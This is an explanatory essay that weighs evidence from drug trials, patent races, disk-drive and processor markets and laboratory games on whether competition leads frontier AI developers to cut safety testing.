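# What evidence from innovation races says about safety corner-cutting by AI developers

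## The corner-cutting argument and its five premises

The corner-cutting argument is that competition among the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) leads each of them to do less safety work than it would without competitors. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, fixing the faults found, guarding against misuse, and researching better ways to do all of this. It takes time, staff and computing power. A company that spends six weeks testing a finished model delays its sales by six weeks, and it loses some of those sales for good if a rival launches something similar in the meantime. Companies may therefore all cut back on safety work even if every one of them would prefer to be careful.

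Companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are usually called frontier developers. Some of them make the corner-cutting argument themselves. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expresses concern that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, can make the dangers of AI more acute, and he called for slower improvement of AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that month that development needs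 to slow. Any of them could in theory slow down alone at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but the industry's proposals depend on rivals acting together.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, makes the weaker claim that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes much further, claiming that when one company announces a breakthrough, others already come under pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. People do not act on every incentive they face, so only evidence about what competitors do can show that the incentive to release early leads them to cut safety testing.

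There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety improvements often improve the product too, so fierce competition should push companies to prevent many types of accident, though not the rare catastrophic ones. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that President Trump and others point to civil or criminal liability as a reason for companies to make their products safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that competition can create pressure to accept risk but denies that it always reduces safety.

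Expert opinion leans towards the worry. In late 2025 Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The panel estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards, with a catastrophe being, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues point out that these figures summarise belief. The figures are also a poor test of the argument, because the description that the experts rated already included the claim that racing raises the risk of unsafe releases. Experts who doubted this claim could show it only by giving a low score.

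### The five premises

Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers respond to their rivals' moves.
2. Position matters: leaders do not use their lead for caution, and laggards take bigger risks.
3. Less time makes worse work.
4. Safety suffers more than other qualities, because buyers cannot see it or because other people bear the harm.
5. What holds in other industries holds for frontier AI.

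Premise 1 requires racing behaviour, which is a change in a firm's effort or timing caused by a rival's move, beyond what shared conditions explain. The premise could be false even if every firm in an industry is hurrying. For example, if cheaper chips let all developers train new models at once, their releases will bunch together even though none of them is reacting to the others, and removing one developer would not change the others' effort or timing.

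In premise 2, a leader is the competitor furthest ahead by some stated measure, such as test scores or revenue, and a laggard is one that trails it. The measure has to be stated because a company can lead on one and trail on another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that worry about a rival turning a technological lead into a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners, and that those prepared to abandon safety may arrive first. A company in front therefore might not spend its lead on safety. Laggards have a further motive to cut corners, which economists call variance-seeking: choosing an option with more spread-out results, even at a lower average, to improve the chance of winning. For example, a football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward, which makes a second goal against it more likely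 but also gives it a better chance of drawing level. The corner-cutting argument can survive without premise 2, since competition might make everybody equally careless, but the premise determines how much comfort to take from seeing a careful company in front.

The clearest statement of premise 3 comes from the study of science. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model a scientist deciding how long to let a project mature. More time improves the work but raises the risk of pre-emption, in which a rival finishes first and the scientist loses most of the reward. The premise fails if rushing cuts only idle time, or if a rich company can replace weeks of testing with more testers and computers.

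Work can get worse without getting less safe, so the argument needs premise 4 to connect the two. Premise 4 rests partly on hidden quality, meaning a product feature that buyers cannot check before or soon after buying. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies would invest the right amount in safety if markets worked well and everyone knew a product's expected harm, but that buyers of AI know little about it. Waiting to see whether a product fails is a bad way to learn about failures that nobody can undo. Premise 4 also rests on external harm, which is damage to people other than the developer and its customers. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of people without their consent, and those victims need not be the developer's customers. Premise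 4 looks weak where neither condition holds. A chatbot that invents facts soon annoys its paying users, so its maker has good commercial reasons to fix it.

Premise 5 often goes unstated. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) relied on it to explain why AI developers may find it hard to commit to strict standards on their own, citing early commercial airlines, some of which cut corners on safety procedures to keep ticket prices competitive. The comparison could understate or overstate corner-cutting by AI developers. An airline's crashes harm its own customers, which gives it a reason for care that a developer lacks when its model harms strangers, so AI developers might cut more corners than airlines did. But they might also cut fewer, because a company that investors are eager to fund may not face the thin margins that put pressure on airlines.

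These premises concern different outcomes, which discussions of AI often confuse. A laboratory that finishes sooner by working weekends has gone faster without taking a bigger risk. A firm that stakes its whole budget on an untried design has taken a bigger risk, but perhaps only with its investors' money, and neither the laboratory nor the firm has yet harmed an outsider. Formal models such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) can show how speed and danger rise together under given assumptions, but we need observation to tell whether companies fit those assumptions.

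### What counts as a race, and as corner-cutting

An innovation race is a contest in which rivals work on the same or competing inventions and finishing earlier brings a larger reward. In a patent race, the prize is the exclusive legal right to an invention. The most famous example, given in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017), is the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for patents on it on February 14, 1876, and Bell got the patent. Economists have modelled such contests since the 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) bases its model of AI development on that work. In a product race, the prize is the sales, users or investment that a firm wins by launching first or best. In a priority race, scientists compete for the credit of publishing first, and the losers are said to be "scooped"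 (Hill and Stein, 2025, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*).

A race differs from ordinary competition in how much a competitor can lose through delay. If one of two cement makers competing on price opens a new plant a month late, it loses roughly a month's sales. In a race, a month's delay can lose a prize that won't be offered again. The difference is one of degree, since a late product usually still finds some buyers. Frontier AI is clearly a product race, but many of the people leading it seem to think the prize is far larger than sales, and that belief can shape their behaviour even if it is wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests assuming that key decision-makers equate winning the race to AGI with deciding the fate of humanity.

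Corner-cutting is leaving out or shortening safety work that the developer would have done without the rival. Suppose a developer has always run a two-week test, its engineers learn that the test can detect nothing their other tests miss, and a rival's launch prompts them to drop it. The rival caused the change, but this is not corner-cutting, because a test that can't reveal any further danger is not safety work. Whether dropping a test counts as corner-cutting depends on what the engineers had good reason to believe at the time. A test that found nothing in its last ten runs may still detect a danger in a later one, and a company in a hurry has a motive to call a slow test useless.

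A developer might skip a test for dangerous biological knowledge because its managers think the danger is fanciful, and it would have done so even without a rival. This may well be negligent, and more dangerous than many cases of corner-cutting. It still falls outside the definition because easing competition, for example through a truce between rivals, would not have brought the test back, though a legal duty to test might. In many real cases, competition will explain only part of the cut. If a developer cuts its testing from eight weeks to two, and would have cut it to five without the rival, competition accounts for three of the six lost weeks.

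### Why direct evidence is scarce

Researchers can't observe the same company at the same moment both with and without its rival, so every study has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. This is harder when the losers of a race are difficult to trace. The loser of a patent race receives no patent, so Thompson and Kuhn used patent office files to identify losers. Losers are almost three times as likely to abandon the invention, Thompson told MIT Sloan, and abandoned projects leave few records. This gap is a serious problem for studying risk, because a laggard that took a risk and failed may be missing from the data, while one that succeeded will look, years later, like a bold leader.

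Safety effort is hard to measure even in firms that survive. Companies track sales, patents and research budgets, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that in AI, hours of safety work are difficult to separate from hours spent improving the product. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably is doing both. Frontier developers know which safety problems arose in development and how their models performed on internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says much of this information is undisclosed. It adds that without incident reporting and monitoring, outsiders can hardly tell how consistently companies apply their own safety practices.

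Detailed data on research competition have long been scarce. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) wrote in *Racing to Invest?* that a "paucity" of such data had left theories in the field relatively untested. A review on the legal site Jotwell of Hill and Stein's work said it had proven difficult to measure whether competition for patents or academic credit lowers quality. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) still calls the direct evidence on AI limited. Researchers have therefore studied settings where data are available, which is why so much of the evidence comes from drug companies, patent files, protein structures and laboratory games.

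### How researchers isolate a rival's effect

The simplest design is correlation with controls. Researchers check whether firms act differently when their rivals push harder, and use statistics to remove the other influences they have measured. Cockburn and Henderson had internal data on research programmes at ten major drug companies. If each company matched its rivals' spending, their budgets would rise and fall together. But budgets also rise together when a scientific advance makes a whole class of drugs look promising. After they accounted for such common shocks, only a weak correlation remained. This design can't remove influences that nobody measured, so its reliability depends on which controls are included.

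A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an event that the firms did not choose and that changes the pressure on some of them but not on similar ones. For example, a court ruling might open one market to newcomers but not a neighbouring market. If the two groups of firms were alike beforehand and nothing else changed for only one of them, any later difference between them comes from the ruling. One comparison in *Race to the Bottom* works partly this way. In structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, Hill and Stein found that the most promising projects drew more competition, took less time and produced worse results. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less weight on publishing first, as we would expect if the race for priority causes the haste. But no outside event sorted the scientists into those jobs, and they may differ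 in other ways, such as in how they choose projects.

Regression discontinuity relies on a sharp cutoff. If a school admits everyone who scores 60 or more, pupils with 59 and pupils with 60 are nearly identical, and a later gap between them is probably due to the school. Thompson and Kuhn applied the idea to firms that filed for patents on the same invention at nearly the same time. The earlier filing takes the contested claims, but with filings so close together, chance plays a large part in which comes first. The method provides little evidence about races that were not close. It also measures the effect of winning rather than the effect of having a rival, since winner and loser both had one.

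Fernández Domingos and Han ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they recorded their predictions and how they would test them before seeing the data. They paired online participants as rival companies that chose in each round between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster but raised a player's own risk of a setback. They predicted that people would play more safely when that risk could reach 90% than when it could reach only 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so they label them exploratory. A new experiment would have to confirm them, because searching through many results can turn up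 patterns that arose by chance. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how the same people would have played alone.

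## Whether firms respond to their rivals' moves

Racing behaviour is a change in effort or timing that a rival's move causes, and it can go in either direction. A firm that hears of a rival's project may double its own team, or it may drop the idea and work on something else. Premise 1 is true in both cases. But the corner-cutting argument holds only if firms respond by speeding up, because a firm that has dropped out or decided to wait is in no hurry.

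AI developers can seem to be racing when they are responding to the same news, as when cheaper chips lead them all to release new models at about the same time. They can also seem to be racing when one learns from another, which economists call a spillover. If one company publishes an encouraging result, another may step up its own work because success now seems likelier. The rival caused this change, but only by supplying information. To check for this, we can ask whether the second company would have done the same if a university had published the result. If so, the result is a change in shared conditions, like cheaper chips, and the response to it isn't racing.

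The explanations imply different patterns in the data. If firms are racing, their spending should be linked even after we account for shared news. A rival's discovery should also make a firm's own research less rewarding, because there is one fewer prize to find. If firms learn from each other, a rival's discovery should make their own research more productive.

### Research budgets inside drug companies

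Cockburn and Henderson looked for these patterns in drug discovery, the search for promising compounds that comes before any testing in patients. Other writers had often cited the drug industry as a prime example of racing. The patterns are hard to detect in a company's total research budget, because a firm that responds to a rival's heart research by moving money from antibiotics to its own heart research spends the same as before. Cockburn and Henderson had the companies' internal figures for each research programme, covering more than 17 years, so they could compare what different firms spent on the same line of work.

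Cockburn and Henderson were testing an idea from game theory. If the winner takes everything, each firm gains by outspending the others, so all of them spend more and their relative chances end up where they started. In the simplest version, firms play tit for tat, each raising its budget when a rival does. The data did not fit this. The weak correlation between firms' spending did not hold up once Cockburn and Henderson included measures of how promising the science looked. In case steady levels of spending hid short bursts of reaction, they also examined changes in spending and a measure of surprises in spending that they called "news". They found no correlation between firms in either. A firm's spending did follow its own past spending very closely. One reason may be the cost of adjustment, since a laboratory cannot hire and equip a new team of chemists every time a rival makes a move.

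Cockburn and Henderson also found that a firm's own research tended to be more productive when its rivals got better results, whereas in a winner-take-all race, each rival's success would leave less for the firm to discover. They interpret this as evidence that firms learned a great deal from one another. But a field with many promising opportunities would also make all its firms more productive at once, so their interpretation depends on how well they measured scientific opportunity.

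Cockburn and Henderson warn that their results don't rule out strategic behaviour, because models of competition can produce many different spending patterns. Suppose two firms both spend heavily from the first day because each expects the other to. Their budgets never change, so the correlation is zero, yet either firm would spend less if the other dropped out. The study is therefore good evidence against tit-for-tat spending and against races in which firms spend most of the prize's value trying to win it, but much weaker evidence that rivals don't matter. It also covers only the stage furthest from the market, and Cockburn and Henderson note that competition may work differently once a drug reaches clinical trials. Four drug companies helped pay for the research.

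### Drugs that arrive together

Similar drugs reach the market close together. DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, identified 72 classes of drugs that have a similar structure or mechanism and treat the same conditions. They compared the first drug approved in the US in each class with the 235 that followed across all classes. In the 1970s, the first drug was the only one in its class for a median of 10.2 years. By the late 1990s, the median was 1.2 years.

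Most later drugs in recent classes were already in human testing when the first drug in their class was approved. Their makers were therefore not waiting for a breakthrough and then copying it, as critics who call these drugs "me-too" products believe. In classes whose first drug was approved between 1995 and 1998, 96% of the later drugs with known dates had entered human testing before that approval, and 67% had reached the large final trials. In the 1970s, the share in human testing was 27%. The first drug on the market was often not the first to enter trials.

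The same research group, the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, later found much the same in an analysis of 40 drug classes. Applied Clinical Trials' *Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races* (2015) reported that 90% of the later drugs from 2005 to 2011 had at least begun human trials, or applied in the US to begin them, before the first drug in their class won approval. Half of the competing products launched within 2.3 years of that approval.

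This contest can fairly be called a race, since several firms were working on the same kind of drug at once, but the dates don't show whether any of them sped up because of the others. DiMasi and Paquette point out that advances in basic biology can give many firms the same leads. The industry had also moved from screening compounds at random towards designing them for particular targets, which made it more likely that several firms would work on one class at the same time. Both are developments that firms could act on without responding to each other. DiMasi and Paquette think that easier entry for generic drugs and cost-cutting by insurers also pushed firms to launch sooner, but they did not measure how much each cause contributed. The industry had a stake in the answer, and a drug makers' trade association helped to fund DiMasi and Faden (2011), *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*,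 which again concluded that firms were racing and not imitating.

### Patent races and their losers

Patents offer a partial way around this problem, because the loser of a patent race suffers a setback that a rival plainly caused. The US patent office normally keeps a new application secret for 18 months, so two firms that apply for the same invention within that time can't look up each other's applications. The examiner sees both and rejects any claim in the later application that the earlier one already covers. Thompson and Kuhn searched more than four million examiners' documents for such rejections. In one case, Cardiac Pacemakers filed an application in April 2005 for a way of detecting events in the heart, and its competitor Pacesetter filed an overlapping one eight months later. Both companies got patents, but the examiner refused some of what Pacesetter had claimed.

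Between 10% and 11% of patents were in such races. MIT Sloan (2020) gives the share in the published study as 16% in computing, 13% in communications and 5% in biotechnology. Races were concentrated in crowded fields. Thompson and Kuhn found that examiners had narrowed 93% of the patents in races, compared with 74% of all patents. Publicly traded firms in races also spent about 9% more on research per employee than patenting firms in general, and they had filed 53% more patents. These differences do not show that racing made firms work harder, because a firm that files more patents will end up in races more often even if it pays no attention to its rivals.

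In IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation*, Thompson adds that firms in contested fields seem to patent in smaller steps instead of waiting for bigger milestones. This would be racing behaviour if the firms were filing early to beat a rival, but they may be patenting small steps because a crowded field has no larger ones left.

The 10% figure therefore measures how common contests are, not how often firms react to a competitor. Thompson and Kuhn acknowledge that some of the firms presumably didn't know they were in a race. The method would count two companies as racing if they read the same journal article and filed within a few months of each other, even if neither was reacting to the other. It also misses any race in which one side gave up early, perhaps because it saw that it was behind, so it leaves out some firms that reacted strongly to a rival.

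Thompson and Kuhn compared firms that filed for patents within six months of each other, where chance largely settles the order. After the race, winners were 11% more likely than losers to do any follow-on research, and they did 14% more of it in total. Their later work also stayed closer to the original invention. Thompson and Kuhn measured follow-on research by how often a firm's later patents cited its own earlier one, an imperfect measure because citing habits vary. They regard their estimates as lower bounds because many of the weakest losing applications drop out of the data.

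Losers often changed course. About a third abandoned their applications. The rest usually got a patent on whatever the winner had not claimed, and many seem to have "invented around" the winner by looking for another technical route. This is the clearest evidence so far that a rival's move changes what a firm does, though losers mostly responded by moving away from the contested invention. Since the 14% is a difference between winners and losers, we can't tell how much of it comes from winners pressing on and how much from losers easing off.

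Patent-race theory usually gives each firm a single project, so a defeat should show up in its research spending and profits. Thompson and Kuhn found no such effect for the firm as a whole. Large companies enter so many races that their wins and losses nearly cancel out, and most of the 100 biggest patenters won about half of theirs. A firm with one main project would have no other races to offset a loss. Fewer firms had very lopsided records than coin tosses would produce, which hints at a wider reaction. Thompson and Kuhn suspect, but did not test directly, that firms on a losing run either invest more or quit. If they are right, some firms speed up when a rival beats them.

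In *Beyond the finish line*, Hong (2024) also used simultaneous patent applications and found a stronger effect among leading technology firms. Those that lost a race later innovated more than the winners. The effect was larger in firms with more short-term investors and in firms whose chief executives had less protection from shareholders, and Hong attributes it to pressure on managers. This conflicts with Thompson and Kuhn's finding that losing has no lasting effect on a firm, though perhaps less than it seems to. They looked at research spending and profits, and a firm can produce more inventions on the same budget. Losers may also work less on the lost invention and more on everything else. If Hong is right, losing can make managers push harder, as the corner-cutting argument requires, but here they do so after the race is over.

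### A rule that made rivals easier to watch

Drug companies were once largely free to keep failed trials quiet. In 2017 a US regulation, the Final Rule, began requiring them to post trial results promptly even if the drug never reached the market. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues studied what companies did once they could expect to see more of each other's results. They focused on Phase 2 trials, which test a drug in up to several hundred patients to see whether it works. The share of companies' Phase 2 trials with results available within two years rose from 68% to 78%. Failed trials accounted for most of the increase, with their share rising from 60% to 75%.

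Companies then slowed down. The median Phase 2 trial took about 700 days before the new rule and about 900 after it. The share of Phase 1 trials, the small early safety studies, that companies followed up with another trial within a year fell from almost 70% to less than half. Two years in, cancer trials had about eight active sites (hospitals and clinics that treat the patients) before the rule and fewer than four after it.

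This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed around 2017 could have caused the slowdown. Universities and other non-commercial sponsors also began to report much more, with their reporting rate rising from around 20% to around 60%, but they slowed down little or not at all. If paperwork or rising costs had caused the delay, they should have slowed these sponsors too. The pattern remained when the data were cut off at March 2020 to exclude the pandemic. The slowdown began slightly before 2017, among trials that started in 2015 and 2016. Companies may have been preparing for a rule that regulators had announced in 2014, or a trend may already have been under way.

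Companies might have slowed down to learn from rivals, or to delay revealing their own failures. Cunningham and colleagues found support for the first explanation. After 2017, companies were slower to finish a cancer trial when many trials of related drugs had ended but not yet reported results, which is when a company can learn the most by waiting.

They also separated learning from competition by sorting other companies' drugs into two overlapping groups. Drugs with the same mechanism of action work in the same way in the body, so their trials help a company predict whether its own drug will work. Drugs in the same therapeutic class compete for the same patients. The table shows how much a company's chance of starting a Phase 2 trial of its own drug in a given month changes, in percentage points, when the number of such results from other companies rises by one standard deviation (a typical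 amount of variation).

| Other companies' drugs | Successful trials | Unsuccessful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism of action | +1.65 | −1.17 |
| Same therapeutic class | −1.08 | +1.86 |

These are large effects, since in an average month companies started Phase 2 trials for only about 1% of drugs. In the first row, companies become more likely to start a trial after good news and less likely after bad news, as they would if a university had run the trials. The second row reflects rivalry. Companies become less likely to start a trial when a competitor succeeds and more likely when it fails, although the estimate for success is the least certain of the four. So drug companies do respond to competitors, but on this evidence they don't race to catch up when a rival succeeds at this stage, since a race would have made them more likely to start a trial.

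### When rivalry hurries firms and when it makes them wait

A simplified version of a model by Cunningham and colleagues, with invented numbers, shows what determines whether a firm runs a drug trial now or waits for its rival's result. Two firms each face this choice. A trial costs $30 million and succeeds half the time, independently of the other firm's trial. A drug with no competitor earns $100 million, while two successful drugs earn $40 million each. Waiting reduces the value of any gain by a tenth.

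A firm with no rival would start its trial at once, for an expected gain of $20 million. If two rival firms both start at once, each has a one-in-four chance of earning $100 million and a one-in-four chance of earning $40 million. That comes to $35 million on average, or $5 million after the cost of the trial. A firm that waits can skip its trial if the rival succeeds. If the rival fails, which happens half the time, the firm can go ahead with an expected gain of $20 million. Waiting is therefore worth $10 million, or $9 million after the reduction for delay. That is more than the $5 million from starting at once, so having a rival leads the firm to wait. If the two drugs worked in the same way, waiting would be even more attractive, because the firm would also learn from the rival's result whether its own drug was likely to work.

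Now suppose that the trial costs only $10 million and that a firm arriving after a rival's success earns nothing. Starting at once is worth $25 million and waiting is worth $18 million, so delay costs the firm $7 million, compared with $4 million if it had no rival. Rivalry now gives the firm more reason to hurry, because latecomers lose the prize and a wasted trial is cheap.

Much of the evidence fits this account. Drug trials are expensive, and the Final Rule made it easier to learn from other companies' trials, so companies waited. Thompson suggests in IPWatchdog that biotechnology may have few patent races because firms buy competitors or leave a field before they risk paying for trials and ending up without a patent. The structural biologists Hill and Stein studied lose much of the credit if someone else publishes first, and they finished sooner on the projects that drew the most competition.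 Lerner's 1997 study, which Thompson and Kuhn cite as early support for a patent-race model, covers disk-drive makers, who also stood to lose by being late.

Rivals should also have the most influence on a developer just before launch, when it runs its final safety tests. By then it has paid for the research and can't get that money back by waiting, but each further week of delay may still lose sales to a rival. Cockburn and Henderson's weak correlations come from early in the process, when most of the money is still unspent and the launch is years away.

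## Whether leaders slow down

How a firm responds to a rival may also depend on which of them is ahead. A leader could spend extra weeks on testing and still launch first. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the hope that an AI company far ahead of its rivals would have time and money for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. For that to happen, leaders have to ease off and put the time and money they save into safety. Economists have studied at length whether leaders ease off, but have looked much less at what they do with the savings.

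### Why theory gives both answers

Suppose a company sells the only disk drive on the market and earns $100 million a year from it. A better drive would earn $120 million a year but take all of the old drive's customers, so the company would gain only $20 million a year by launching it. A newcomer has no old sales to lose, so if it launched the better drive and earned $60 million a year competing with the old one, the whole amount would be a gain. Economists call the established company's weaker incentive the replacement effect. Kenneth Arrow described it in 1962, and Jennifer Reinganum included it in a model of an innovation race in 1983.

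Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the company should also count what it loses if the newcomer gets there first. If its earnings would then fall to $30 million, and one of the two firms is certain to launch the better drive, the company will earn either $120 million or $30 million a year. The new drive is therefore worth $90 million a year to the company and only $60 million to the newcomer, so the company has more reason to hurry. It has this stronger incentive whenever one seller with both products would earn more than two competing sellers earn together.

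Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, explains that Reinganum reaches the opposite conclusion from Gilbert and Newbery because they make different assumptions about the threat. Gilbert and Newbery assume that somebody will certainly launch the new product, so the established company will lose its old profits whatever it does. In Reinganum's model, nobody knows when either firm will succeed, and the established company keeps collecting its old profits until one of them does. Working faster ends those profits sooner. The effect is strongest if the new drive is so good that nobody would buy the old one. Winning is then worth $120 million to either firm, but only the established company gives up $100 million a year by hurrying. A leader should therefore speed up when it is sure that a rival is about to arrive, and work more slowly when the threat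 is uncertain or remote.

*An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) reviews another family of models, which leave out the old product and treat the race as a series of stages, so one firm can be ahead of another. In these models, how hard a leader works depends on the size of its lead. If each dollar of research moves a firm forward by a known amount, the smallest lead ends the contest. The follower can see that it will never catch up with a leader that matches its effort, so it quits, and the leader finishes the project under almost no pressure. In Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1987 model, progress depends partly on luck, so the follower still has a chance of winning and stays in, but it spends less than the leader and tends to fall further behind. Competition is fiercest when the firms are level, because whichever pulls ahead will probably win.

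Doraszelski thought that real followers often fight back. When the company Celera Genomics set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up. Celera, which had started behind, completed a draft in 2000. To explain such cases, Doraszelski wrote a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment as

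h = λu + γz^ψ

where u is the firm's current effort, z is the knowledge it has built up, and λ, γ and ψ set how much each of these counts. Many older models in effect set γ to zero, so that past work does nothing for a firm's chances today. If γ is positive, a leader with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of success even in a week when its researchers do little. It also gains less from an actual discovery, because the value of its position already reflects the likelihood that it will win. The leader therefore eases off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader does. The follower may still do less early on, if knowledge becomes more productive as it accumulates (ψ above 1).

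### Disk drives

Disk drive makers competed for decades to store more data in less space, and trade publications recorded their progress each year. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, accounted for technological opportunity, shortage of finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry, and found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's theory implies. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants. Rivals should matter less to a firm in either situation, which supports the view that competition contributed to the pattern. If followers had advanced faster only because copying is easy, the pattern should have been just as strong among firms that made drives for their own use.

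Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues later followed recording density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk, across the industry's history. They also found leapfrogging, in that one year's technology leaders were less likely to innovate the next year than the firms right behind them. But they had little success explaining the wider pattern by the firms' competitive strategies, and laggards survived longer than would be expected in a winner-take-all race. A largely random process fitted the pattern better. *Selection and variation in organizational evolution* (Carroll, Harrison and McKendrick, 2012) developed this idea into a model in which chance plays a large part in each firm's progress, so leaders tend to stay ahead but are not guaranteed to.

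Leapfrogging may also reflect the timing of product launches. A firm often takes the lead by launching a new drive, and then needs time to develop the next one. It will look slow in the year after a launch even if its engineers are working as hard as before. Studies that count product improvements can't easily distinguish a leader that has relaxed from one that is between launches.

Leaders sometimes advanced faster than their rivals. Wu used data from 2005 to 2010 to compare firms whose best drive in the previous quarter was above the median capacity with firms whose best drive was below it. The firms above the median made larger average improvements in all seven submarkets. In desktop drives they added 124 gigabytes a quarter, against 99 for the others, and in 2.5-inch notebook drives they added 76 against 40. These figures overstate the leaders' advantage, because a firm with a bigger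 drive gains more gigabytes from the same percentage improvement. Improvements also varied enormously between quarters. Still, the averages give no sign that the leading firms had stopped trying.

Leaders may ease off mainly when an industry moves from one product generation to the next. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which tests a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997, concludes that leadership persists in mature product generations. A new generation gives small firms a chance to sell their own innovations.

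### Why established makers switched late

Each generation of hard disk drives used smaller disks. Across five generations, only about half of the established makers ever produced the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. Igami (2017) tried to explain the delay in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*. The leaders here are incumbents, the firms already selling the older size, whether or not they had the best technology.

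Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers swapped one size for the other, and from this calculated what firms would earn with any given number of competitors. Igami then estimated the costs of adopting the new size that best explained when firms had entered, switched or quit. The resulting model of the industry let Igami remove one motive at a time.

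The table gives the results from Igami's 2013 working version. The gap is the percentage of newcomers that had adopted the new size minus the percentage of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulated industry | Gap |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore the sales their old drives would lose | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore their own influence on rivals | 16.5 |
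| Incumbents and newcomers face the same adoption cost | 51.7 |

Without the replacement effect, which Igami calls cannibalisation, the gap shrinks by about half, or about five points. The published study attributes 57% or more of the gap to this effect. The wish to pre-empt rivals worked in the other direction, and without it the gap would have been 59% wider, or about six points. So the force Reinganum described and the one Gilbert and Newbery described were both real, and in these simulations they were roughly similar in size.

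Incumbents adopted the new size late even though it cost them less than half of what it cost newcomers. This counts against the popular explanation that big old companies are too bureaucratic to innovate. The comparison is a little unfair to newcomers because their figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and Igami allows that newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself.

A leader can delay for years and then rush. In the model, an incumbent's chance of switching in a given year rose to 37% in the late 1980s, when demand for the new drives was about to take off, and then fell to 1%. By then a dozen firms were making the new size, and another firm had little to gain from joining them.

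All of these figures depend on the assumption that firms correctly anticipated how the market would develop. They can't be checked against a real case, because nobody can observe a disk-drive industry in which incumbents don't care about their old products. Igami also could not calculate standard errors for the adoption costs, so we don't know how precise those estimates are.

### Intel without AMD

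Personal computer processors are a second case, with Intel as the dominant firm and AMD as its smaller rival. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) modeled the industry and simulated it without AMD. In the simulation, innovation in product quality was 4.2% higher, but consumers would still have been worse off by $12 billion a year because Intel would have charged more.

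A dominant firm can have reason to keep innovating even without a rival. Goettler and Gordon explain that processors last for years, so Intel competes with the chips it has already sold. People who own a working computer will buy another only if it is noticeably better. The chips in their old machines bring Intel no further income, so a new chip displaces much less profit than a new disk drive does in the replacement-effect example. A monopolist can also charge more for each improvement, which increases its reward for innovating.

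The result depends on the market. According to Goettler's summary of the study, competition raises innovation if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, or if the market is growing fast. The estimated difference is small, so the safest reading is that losing AMD would have changed Intel's pace very little. Because the simulation compares Intel with a rival to Intel without one, it can't show whether Intel worked less hard as its lead over AMD widened.

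### Races in the laboratory

For the experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people in Montreal play 470 races in pairs. In each round, a player chose no effort, low effort (1 point of progress) or high effort (2 points). High effort cost four times as much as low. If both players made some effort, each gained an extra point, to represent what firms learn from each other. The first to reach 16 points won a prize worth five Canadian dollars, and players who got there in the same round with equal scores shared it. Some pairs started level, and in others the researchers gave one player a lead of two or four points. Players could see both scores.

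Players worked hardest when they were tied. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average effort in the longer races was 1.65 when tied, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. The order was the same in shorter races. Players who started with a lead won about 95% of the time.

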